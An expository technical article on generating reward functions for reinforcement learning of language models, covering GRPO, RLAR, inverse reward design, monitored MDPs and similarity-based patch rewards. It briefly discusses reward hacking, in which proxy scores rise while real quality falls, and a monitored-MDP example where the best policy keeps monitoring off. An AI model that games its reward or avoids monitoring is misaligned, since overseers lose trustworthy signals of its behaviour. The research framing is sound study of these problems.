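# Automatically generating reward functions for tasks that lack one

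## What a reward function does and how a task can lack one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. A rule called the *reward function* gives the system's behaviour a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks have an obvious reward function, such as comparing the answer to a sum with the known result, but many do not. Nobody has a formula for a good short story, and often nobody can run the tests that would show whether a repaired program works. Automatic reward generation means having a system build the missing rule, for instance by measuring how close an output comes to a good example, training a neural network to give scores, or writing a scoring program. The usefulness of this *generated reward* depends on whether it scores better behaviour above worse, and whether it still does so after a full training run in which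 the learner tries to raise its score.

### Training by trial

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its current way of choosing an action is called the *policy*. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without ever being shown a correct action. If the designer had typed 80 instead of 70, the same procedure would have produced an overheated room just as reliably.

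Language-model training keeps this loop and changes the parts. The policy is the model itself, which already writes fluent text before this stage begins. The action is a whole response to a prompt, and the reward usually arrives once, after the last word. The trainer then needs some idea of whether a response was better or worse than the model's usual attempt at that prompt. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), one of the most popular methods for training models to reason, gets this from repetition. The model answers the same prompt several times, the reward function scores every answer, and answer *i* receives an *advantage*:

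Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of the answer, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. With four answers, and a checker that gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Rewards in the group | μ | σ | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
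|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 (no update) |

When only one answer in the group is right, the update strongly reinforces it. When all four are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the average and the policy does not change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, multiplied by the contrast between the right answers and the wrong ones. An evenly split group therefore has the most effect.

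Adding 10 to every score in a group, or doubling every score, does not change the advantages. GRPO uses only the order and relative spacing of the scores for answers to the same prompt, so a generated reward does not need a meaningful absolute scale. But if the reward ranks the answers in the wrong order, GRPO updates the policy in the wrong direction.

Many versions also subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Some recipes, such as that of *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), omit the penalty to encourage exploration.

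### What the number stands for

The *intended objective* is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone can compute it. A *proxy reward* is a computable reward used in place of it. The thermostat's designer may want the occupants to be comfortable, and the temperature band is a proxy for that.

A *verifiable reward* is a proxy computed by a fixed check, such as matching a known answer or running tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a constant reward if a deterministic function verifies that the answer is correct and zero otherwise. A *reward model* is a neural network trained to score behaviour, often from records of which of two responses people preferred. A *judge* is a language model prompted to score an output or decide whether it meets a criterion.

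Reward models and judges can score tasks that no fixed check covers, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that these scores are still proxies. Scores from fixed checks are proxies too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer doesn't assess the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess with invented working gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

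The same survey separates a fault in the proxy from what training does with that fault. A proxy is misspecified when it orders outputs differently from the intended objective. *Reward hacking* happens during optimisation: the proxy reward rises while the intended objective gains nothing or gets worse. A misspecified proxy can look harmless for a while, because early in training high scores and real quality tend to go together. Strong optimisation then carries the policy towards unusual outputs, of a kind scarcely present in the data behind the proxy, and there the two come apart. (Whether a given pair of rewards permits this at all has a formal answer, which needs more machinery.)

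### Five situations that look like a missing reward

A task lacks a reward function when no available rule ranks its possible results as the intended objective would. People also use the phrase more loosely, which hides differences that determine what a system should build.

When a developer fixes a bug in an open-source program, the fix stays on public record as a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. Suppose we want to train a language model to write such patches. The natural way to compute its reward is to apply the model's patch and run the project's tests, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls execution the most faithful reward for this work. But running a real project takes a lot of computation, and often no working environment exists to run it in. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using about 11 million code changes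 from GitHub, a site where developers share code. They had the human's patch for each change and computed their training reward without running any tests.

The task Wei and colleagues studied is a case of *a reference answer but no way to compare with it*. A *reference answer* is an example of a good output, here the developer's patch. For a sum, the reference answer is enough, because a grader can check whether the output equals it. That check doesn't work for patches, because two patches that share hardly a line can both fix the fault, while changing one character can break a patch that works. Wei and colleagues compared the patches' text instead. An output in the wrong format scores −1, and any other patch gets a score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python routine that measures how closely two sequences match.

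That supplies a comparison, though not necessarily the one the task needs. Suppose four patches score 0.95, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40, and only the last fixes the fault, using a different method from the developer's. The GRPO advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.70 and −0.93, so training discourages the only working patch most strongly. The formula allows this to happen, but how often it does in practice is an empirical question.

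If the developer's patch is missing too, the task has only the complaint and no signal at all. Creative writing often lacks a signal as well, since many different stories can be good and their quality depends on the context and the reader. Quality in such tasks is still not arbitrary, because people can judge it, but the tasks lack a computable version of that judgement. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) starts from the fact that developers review one another's patches by reasoning about the code, without designing new tests for every submission.

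Some tasks have *a check of necessary conditions only*. For example, a program can confirm that a patch is valid code. Failing this check rules a patch out, but passing it proves little, since an edit that only rewords a comment also passes. Whether a check belongs in this group depends on both the check and the intended objective. Comparing final answers is a complete check if only the answer matters, but if the aim is sound reasoning, it tests only one of the necessary conditions.

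*A reward built for a different task* is easier to overlook, because it returns a plausible number for almost anything. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, argue that training on human feedback works well for broad qualities such as helpfulness but poorly for multi-step reasoning. A reward model trained on people's preferences between chat replies would still score a patch, but the score wouldn't show that the model was never trained to distinguish a working patch from a broken one.

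Finally, a task may have *a correct success signal that is too rare to learn from*. Suppose the tests do run, but the model fixes a particular fault only once in a thousand attempts. A group of eight attempts then contains no success about 99% of the time (the bottom row of the table above), and the policy doesn't change. Milder versions of this are common. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. They also found that for a problem the model solves 5% of the time, a group needs 69 answers to give 95% of the update that unlimited sampling would give.

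### Why rare success calls for shaping

That last task has a reward by the definition above, because its tests correctly rank a working patch above a broken one. But the learner gets no information about which failures came close. The remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to the existing one.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) test agents in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A learner that moves at random may never reach the goal within its training budget. With the sparse reward alone, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes at the end of training. With intermediate rewards that a language model wrote and then revised after short trial runs, they succeeded in 97.6%.

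Shaping can even come with a guarantee. In *potential-based* shaping the extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is a guess at how close a state is to the goal, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode with the usual discounting, the terms cancel in pairs: the +γΦ(s′) of one step meets the −Φ of the same state in the next. All that remains is minus the potential of the starting state, plus a term for the final state, which vanishes if every end state has potential zero. No choice of actions changes that remainder. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, following a theorem of Ng and colleagues from 1999, the best policies therefore stay the best even when Φ is wrong. A poor guess may waste training time,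 but it does not change the task.

Most shaping in practice lacks this protection. Designers add plain bonuses, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, and an agent that receives a bonus at every step can collect more reward by prolonging the episode than by finishing it. The rewards behind the 97.6% were of this unprotected kind, but the figure is still easy to interpret because it measures how often the agent reached the goal, not how many bonuses it collected. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise distinguishes classical shaping, which supplements the task reward and keeps the original objective as the measure of success, from replacing the reward. When a task has no reward, that measure is missing too, so the people who build one must also find another way to tell whether it is any good.

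### Curiosity rewards specify no task

A *curiosity* reward, also known as an intrinsic reward, is another kind of automatic reward with a long history, but it solves a different problem. The agent receives it for encountering something new. Random network distillation, which Wang, Tang and colleagues used as a baseline, does this with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output on the states the agent visits. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar, so rewarding the agent in proportion to the error encourages it to seek unfamiliar states.

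Nothing in this procedure refers to keys, doors or goals. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, separates extrinsic rewards, which express the objective of a task, from intrinsic rewards, which often have no connection with any particular task and encourage generally useful behaviour such as exploration. For example, an agent could earn a lot of curiosity reward by exploring a building without ever doing the task it was sent there to do. A generated task reward is extrinsic, even though a machine wrote it, because it has to specify which results people want.

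Curiosity rewards do not guarantee useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either make an inspection that teaches it something about its world or keep a random display running. One of the rewards analysed gives the agent 1/√(N+1) for an observation that has already occurred N times. The display keeps producing less-visited labels, while inspection yields few new observations. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection. Rewards for surprise have a similar flaw, because they keep rewarding the agent for the display's randomness even though the agent already knows about it.

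Designers who use curiosity in language-model training tie it to a task reward. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for responses to which the model itself assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward to keep the model from drifting into improbable and inaccurate text. A response with a task reward of zero therefore gets no curiosity bonus.

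## How a system recognises that no available reward fits

When a new task arrives, a system that generates reward functions must first decide whether any reward it already has would rank the possible results roughly as the intended objective does. Its existing rewards might include a few reward models, an answer checker and a program that runs tests. Building a new reward when an existing one would work wastes some computation, but if the system chooses an existing reward that doesn't fit, a whole training run pushes the policy towards the wrong behaviour. The second mistake is harder to notice because the ill-fitting reward still returns plausible numbers.

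### Sorting rules that designers fix in advance

Designers can decide before training which tasks no available reward fits, by sorting tasks into classes and giving each class a scorer. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, describes such a rule for an agent that operates computers through screenshots, clicks and typing. In games, a program reads the score or level from the running game. For browsing tasks that require the agent to find an answer, a judge compares its answer with a reference answer. Open-ended tasks on ordinary websites have neither a checker nor a reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 itself scores those attempts, using the text history and the last five screenshots.

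The ByteDance team tested this self-scoring on 300 attempts that people had labelled. The scorer reached an F1 score of 83.8, a measure that falls when it accepts failures or misses successes, and it accepted failures relatively often. Reinforcement learning as a whole still raised the agent's accuracy on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of realistic web tasks, from 83.7% to 88.2%. According to the team, a failed attempt also contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake still reinforces some good behaviour.

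*StructVRM* (2025), also from ByteDance, sorts exam questions with images into three groups. About 63% of the questions in its analysis are *verifiable*, such as multiple-choice questions, and it scores these by exact matching. The other 37% are *hard to verify* (several blanks to fill) or *non-verifiable* (open-ended answers). For these, a trained model compares each part of the answer with the reference answer, and it agreed with human experts 96.83% of the time on a held-out set. The sorting also determines the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. The recipe drops the penalty for verifiable questions and keeps a small one for general prompts to guard against reward hacking.

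In StructVRM, a "non-verifiable" question still has a reference answer, while in UI-TARS-2 it has none. The label therefore depends on the tools the designers had as well as on the task. A system that uses a fixed rule also cannot flag a task that belongs to none of the rule's classes.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a sorting based on the task alone. It asks how far the prompt X determines the right output Y:

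R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, I(X;Y) is the part that the prompt removes, and R* is the ratio I(X;Y)/H(Y). The remaining share, 1 − R*, splits into δᵣ, which more information could remove, and δᵤ, which depends on taste and has no settled answer. Suppose a writing task starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. The prompt removes 6, the client's style guide would remove 3 more, and the last bit depends on taste. Then R* = 0.6, δᵣ = 0.3 and δᵤ = 0.1. Majumdar calls a task *fully verifiable* if both gaps are zero, *ideally verifiable* if only δᵣ is positive, and *unverifiable* if δᵤ is positive.

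Distinguishing δᵣ from δᵤ could help a system decide what to do about a gap, since fetching the style guide helps with δᵣ and nothing helps with δᵤ. The distinction doesn't establish whether a competent reward exists. Code with a complete specification counts as fully verifiable even if nobody has written the tests, and creative writing counts as unverifiable even though readers can often tell a good story from a bad one.

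### RLAR leaves the decision to an agent

*RLAR* (reinforcement learning from agent rewards; Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to decide during training whether an available reward fits. Its library of reward tools starts with one general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Llama. For each item, the agent receives the query, the response and a reference answer, then chooses *select* or *synthesize*. If it chooses *select*, it compares the task with the tools' descriptions and picks one. If it chooses *synthesize*, it tries to obtain a tool that the library lacks.

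The agent creates a new reward function in one of two ways, depending on the task. For tasks that depend on meaning, creativity or values, it searches Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, for a reward model of up to 10 billion parameters. It filters and reranks the results, downloads the best match, writes the code to run it, and wraps it as a function with a name and a short description. For tasks with objective answers, it lists up to five possible checks and writes the best one in Python. The check might compare the final answer with a reference in mathematics, or run the code on test cases in programming. For translation, the agent can use a standard formula such as BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference translation.

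RLAR tests each new tool before adding it to its library. For a downloaded model, it checks that the agent's description agrees with the model's documentation. For a checker written by the agent, it analyses the code and confirms that the function loads, accepts one made-up example and returns a number without an error. Of the 118 scripts that the agent wrote, 112 ran successfully. Of the 21 models that its searches found, RLAR deployed 10 and rejected the rest because they were too large, of the wrong type or poorly documented.

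This test doesn't show that a tool scores good answers above bad ones, or that its scores would stay accurate when a learner is trained to raise them. A function that returned 0.5 for every answer would pass. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that RLAR relies on the accuracy of the documentation it finds. A model's page may still list a record that other models have since broken, and someone could write a misleading page to attract the agent.

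### Training results and costs

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a mix of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 37.81 | 29.12 |
| Skywork-Llama reward model for everything | 23.47 | 29.25 |
| A reward that people chose for each kind of task | 33.56 | 44.40 |
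| GPT-5 as judge | 39.89 | 45.85 |
| RLAR | 41.73 | 47.16 |

RLAR did far better than its starting tool used alone. Its lead over the GPT-5 judge is small, at 1.8 points on Llama and 1.3 on Qwen. Two of the nine benchmarks are sets of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where each solved problem adds 3.3 points to the benchmark's score. On Qwen, the RLAR policy solved one more problem than the GPT-5-judge policy in each set, and those two problems account for more than half of the lead. But GPT-5 also graded the chat answers and provided half of the translation score, which probably favours the policy trained on GPT-5's judgements over RLAR's.

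The difference in resource use is clearer. A run of 80 training steps with the GPT-5 judge used about 120 million tokens in paid model calls and over 288 hours of GPU time. RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 hours, because a downloaded model or a script can score answers without calling GPT-5 again.

### Choosing a tool and noticing that none fits

Feng and colleagues tested the agent's choices directly on 400 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each item has one preferred response and three worse ones. A *softmax* formula turns a reward model's four scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model passes the item if the preferred response's share is more than half. The agent was given the query, the responses and descriptions of 50 leading reward models, and had to name the model most likely to pass.

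| Method | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 78.39% |
| Best single model for every item | 87.19% |
| Average score of the top 2 models | 87.44% |
| Average score of all 50 models | 51.51% |
| Agent running on GPT-4o | 88.19% |
| Agent running on GPT-5.1 | 90.44% |
| Best possible choice for every item | 93.47% |

With GPT-5.1, the agent achieved about half the improvement over the best single model that perfect selection would give. Its gain was roughly 13 items out of 400, so the result is encouraging but not very precise. The choice of tool also mattered in training, where scores fell on almost every benchmark when Feng and colleagues replaced selection with a random draw from the finished library.

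The agent had to choose one of the 50 models every time. On about 6.5% of the items (some 26), even the best choice failed. The right response to those items would have been that no available model fits, but the agent got no credit for noticing this. Selection accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the agent decides when to synthesize a new model.

The paper's appendices don't measure this either, but they come closer by recording how often the agent's search found no specialised reward model, which happened for 47.4% of text-infilling instructions, 43.8% of essay-writing instructions and 8.8% of multi-turn conversations. These figures describe what was available on Hugging Face and don't show whether the agent was right to search. When a search fails, RLAR falls back on Skywork-Llama, so it can recognise that no specialised model fits and still use a general-purpose reward.

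The appendices also report how often the agent used each tool. Learned reward models received 96.4% of the calls, and Skywork-Llama alone received 52.5%. This is odd, because mathematics and programming make up about half of the listed training data, and Feng and colleagues found that performance on both fell sharply when they removed the part of RLAR that writes checkers. Either a small number of calls to those checkers had a large effect, or the agent often selected a learned model where a checker would have been better, but the counts don't show which.

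Researchers could easily test this directly by taking tasks for which one tool in the library is known to work, removing that tool in half of the trials, and counting how often the agent synthesizes a new tool when the known tool is gone and selects from the library when it is there. Feng and colleagues do not report this accuracy.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A system can also look at how the rewards behave on the task instead of reading their descriptions. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, estimate how uncertain a reward model is about which of two responses is better. They keep its ranking for the clear pairs and send the uncertain ones to a stronger, more expensive judge. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random, so the uncertainty estimates helped identify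 where the reward model needed help.

Disagreement between reward models gives a similar warning. If five models split three to two over a pair of answers, at least two of them are wrong about it. Averaging their scores can work badly when a few competent models are outnumbered, as the 51.51% in the table above shows. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) presents BayesianRouter, which instead picks one reward model for each pair. It first learns the models' strengths from existing preference data. During training it then uses *Thompson sampling*. It draws a plausible quality for each model from a probability distribution, uses the model with the highest draw, and updates the distribution with the result. BayesianRouter beat both single reward models and ensembles, but like the agent in the RewardBench 2 test, it can only choose among the models it has and cannot reject them all.

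Agreement among models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on similar data can share a blind spot and all be confidently wrong.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward may also fit every situation its designer thought of but fail in a new one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) study this in *Inverse Reward Design*, using a robot in a small grid world. Its designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot encounters lava, which Alice's reward doesn't penalise, following the reward literally makes it drive straight through.

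Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the light of the environment she designed it for. Each route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Alice writes down weights w̃, while the weights that express her real aim are w*. The model assumes that she tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment M̃:

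P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average features of the routes that w̃ produces in M̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule inverts the formula to give a probability for each possible w*.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight drops out of the formula, whatever value Alice gives it. If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights are independent, it learns from Alice's reward that grass is bad, but its belief about lava doesn't change. A cautious planner can take that remaining uncertainty into account. If a detour adds five steps and the penalty for lava could be anything up to 100, it takes the detour.

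In the grid-world experiments, this approach did substantially better than following the written reward literally. The robot still avoided the lava in harder versions where it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. In a follow-up, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system also proposes new environments to the designer, who writes a reward that works in the enlarged set. Each new reward narrows the range of plausible aims before the robot is deployed.

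According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the calculation requires a prior over the true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the updated beliefs. The exact update also requires working out how the robot would behave under every other reward Alice might have written. That is hard even in a grid, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it, and much harder for a language model. But a system could adopt the principle without the calculation, by recording which tasks each reward was designed and tested for and treating its scores on other tasks as unknown.

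### When the reward is sometimes invisible

Some theoretical work uses a special symbol for an unknown reward. *Markov decision processes*, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, assume that the agent always sees its reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies *monitored* Markov decision processes, in which a separate mechanism, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable reward", at each step. The actual reward still counts towards the agent's goal. In one example, the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on. Pressing it is a poor move in itself, but the agent has to do so at first to learn which cell gives a reward. After that, the agent's best policy is to go to that cell with monitoring off and collect a reward it can't see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives other cases,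 such as a reward that is visible only in areas with the right instruments.

An unobserved reward differs from a reward of zero, and treating it as zero distorts training. Suppose a model writes four patches for a bug. Two pass the tests, one fails, and the tests for the fourth crash because of a server fault. If the system records the crash as 0, the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training discourages the fourth patch as strongly as the known failure. If the system leaves the fourth patch out, the others get +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the fourth has no effect on the policy.

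When only some rewards are visible, the agent can train a reward model on those and use it to estimate the rest, as in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025). The same paper calls the problem *hopeless* if the reward is never visible. A task with no reward signal corresponds to this second case, and any reward generated for it has to draw on information from outside the task, such as human preferences or a language model's general knowledge.

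The framework leaves out the hardest part of detection because it assumes that the monitor always signals when a reward is missing. An unsuitable reward function still returns an ordinary number, with no sign that it is unsuitable. To recognise the gap, a system has to work out for itself when to replace that number with ⊥.

### Checks that are informative only when they fail

A reward can also be reliable for some verdicts and unreliable for others. For example, programming tasks often come with a few public tests. A program that fails one is wrong, but one that passes them all may still contain errors the tests don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this *one-sided verifiability* in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, and measured it with two probabilities: q_neg, the chance that a rejected answer is wrong, and q_pos, the chance that an accepted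 answer is wrong. A check is one-sided if q_neg is high and q_pos is well above zero. The table gives their results for answers by the model Qwen3-4B, along with the share of wrong answers each check catches.

| Task and check | q_neg | q_pos | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming), public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO (programming), public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
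| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), format and constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics), the model looks for its own errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

On TACO, nearly two-thirds of the programs that passed were wrong. GRPO would reinforce them all.

The checks in the first three rows test conditions that every correct answer must meet, so a system can know that their rejections are reliable without collecting any data. A language model that looks for errors has no such guarantee, so someone has to measure how reliable its rejections are. Determining q_pos always requires the true answers, which are missing in exactly the situations where one would use such a check.

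Negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO) learns from the rejections alone. Let Δ be the logarithm of an answer's probability under the current policy minus its logarithm under a reference model. Each rejected answer adds a loss of

(2/β) · log(1 + exp(βΔ))

where β is a constant. Lowering this loss makes the answer less likely. The push has strength 1 while the policy and the reference model agree, and fades towards zero as the answer becomes rarer, so the policy doesn't keep running away from mistakes it has already dropped.

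Training a policy to avoid some answers doesn't determine what it should do instead, so NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of answers in the group that passed. If 4 of 16 passed, the weight is 0.25. If none passed, the weight is zero, because the group contains no plausible alternative for the policy to move towards. At the start of training, the total push is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share that passed, so evenly split groups have the most effect, as they do in GRPO. The answers that passed affect only this weight, and NOPO never reinforces them directly.

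Xu and colleagues compared methods mainly by the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO and 52.9% with NOPO. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. NOPO came first on every benchmark except OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B, where the model's search for its own errors caught only 8.8% of wrong answers, which left little for NOPO to train on.

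With a single attempt per problem, GRPO did better than NOPO on CodeContests, raising Qwen3-4B's success rate from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO raised it only to 26.9%. With 512 attempts, NOPO reached 67.0%, while GRPO reached 48.5%, below the untrained model's 51.1%. Avoiding false positives thus preserved more kinds of solution, which is useful if something can later pick out the right one. GRPO would have been better for a user who wants one good answer, even though a fifth of the passes it could reinforce at the start were false.

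### A reward that looks suitable and is not

Most of these methods would have missed a failure in Feng and colleagues' baseline experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same mixture of tasks with each of three learned reward models. Two were Skywork models with leading results on RewardBench, and the third, SeedX, was strong in translation. All three trained policies scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas the starting model had scored 31.99. The instructions for GSM8K required four hash marks before the final answer, while another set in the mixture, Hendrycks-MATH, required the answer in a box. The policies had learned to box every answer, and the reward models had not prevented this.

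The score of zero exaggerates how much the policies' mathematics suffered. Their scores on Hendrycks-MATH rose from 19.8 to between 35.8 and 72.6, with the highest coming from training with SeedX, the translation specialist. Much of the change on both benchmarks is probably due to answer format. These rewards may have been good enough for someone who only wants the right answer, but the trained policies are useless if another program has to read the answer after the hash marks.

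A selector that relies on descriptions has little reason to reject a Skywork model, and the model would pass RLAR's admission test. Checking for disagreement would probably not have revealed the problem, since all three reward models tolerated the same mistake. Inverse reward design suggests that the system should doubt how a reward model scores format if the comparisons used to train it never varied the answer's format, because those comparisons are no evidence of how much format matters. But the system would need to know what the comparisons contained.

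A one-sided check catches the problem, since one line of code that looks for the four hash marks would have rejected every boxed answer. RLAR's policy scored 93.70 on GSM8K, and Feng and colleagues found that the checkers its agent wrote included strict tests of mathematical formatting. Such a check helps only if a person or an agent thinks of the condition, and here the instructions stated it. Feng and colleagues could see the failure at once because GSM8K has known answers in a fixed format, which a task without a reward lacks.

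## Rewards that measure similarity to an example or a described goal

When no available reward fits a task but someone has supplied an example of a good output, a cheap option is to measure how close each attempt comes to that example. The standard can also be a description, such as the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", which a program compares with a picture of the robot. Either way, the reward has the form

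R(y) = S(y, z)

where y is the output, z is the standard, and the similarity S grows as the distance between them shrinks. Training on this reward assumes that closer means better: if S(y, z) is larger than S(y′, z), then y serves the intended objective better than y′. This doesn't have to be true of every conceivable pair. It has to be true of the outputs that the policy actually produces for the same prompt, because those are the ones GRPO compares.

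### Three measures of closeness

Suppose a shop's program should give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, and order totals are always whole euros. The faulty line, `if total > 100:`, excludes orders of exactly 100 euros. The developer's patch changes it to `if total >= 100:`.

*Sequence matching*, which Wei and colleagues used for their patches, compares texts character by character. The Python routine finds the longest stretch that the two texts share, then repeats the search to the left and right of it until nothing more matches. If M is the number of matched characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts, then

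S = 2M / T

The line `if 100 <= total:` is a correct fix with the comparison reversed. The routine matches nine characters, which are "if", "total" with the space before it, and the colon. This line and the developer's each have 16 characters, so the score is 18/32, or 0.56. The line `if total >= 101:` keeps the bug, because for whole numbers "at least 101" means the same as "more than 100". But it differs from the developer's line in only one character, so it scores 30/32, or 0.94.

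*BLEU*, the word-overlap measure that RLAR's agent could use for translation, has this formula:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word runs that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The weights wₙ are usually 1/4 each for runs of one to four words. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. An output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. With several references, a run counts if it occurs in any of them.

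The lines in the shop example are too short to compare long runs of words, so this calculation uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Each name, number and symbol counts as a word. Both candidate lines share four of their five words with the developer's line. The faulty one also shares two of its four pairs, so it scores √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. The correct one scores 0 because it shares no pairs.

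| Line | Fixes the bug? | Sequence matching | BLEU (words and pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if total > 100:` (the original) | No | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| `if total >= 101:` | No | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| `if 100 <= total:` | Yes | 0.56 | 0 |

Both measures rank the correct fix last, below even the unchanged original, so a system that compares code this way needs a separate rule for outputs that change nothing.

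*Embedding similarity* tries to compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text or an image, and training gives related items similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

S = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embedding vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two sentences with no words in common can score highly. But the network that produces the embeddings isn't guaranteed to put more distance between 100 and 101 than between two ways of writing the same comparison.

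Other rewards use a reference answer without measuring how far a response is from it. For example, they may compute the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer, or have a judge grade the response against criteria drawn from it.

### Training on similarity to a developer's patch

Wei and colleagues tested whether partial credit helps by training a second model in the same way, but with a reward of 1 for reproducing the developer's patch exactly and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. Real patches vary so much that this reward still averaged about zero at the end of training, so it gave GRPO almost no information about how to repair code. The model trained with partial credit learned to write better repairs.

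The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Wei and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, giving each model the files that needed editing and letting it write one patch per issue. The starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, solved 5.4% of the issues, and the trained model solved 34.8%. Much of that difference comes from formatting, because only 12.2% of the starting model's patches had the right format, against 95.6% after training. A more informative comparison is with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions word by word. The fine-tuned model got the format right 96.2% of the time and solved 29.6% of the issues, so the similarity reward added about five points that weren't due to formatting. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well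 but look different.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025) gained much less from the same kind of reward in *Satori-SWE*. Their starting model, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, resolved 137 of the 500 issues. Reinforcement learning with string matching raised this to 140.7 on average. The number of issues for which the model wrote syntactically valid code rose much more, from 427 to 478, so syntax errors fell by about 70%.

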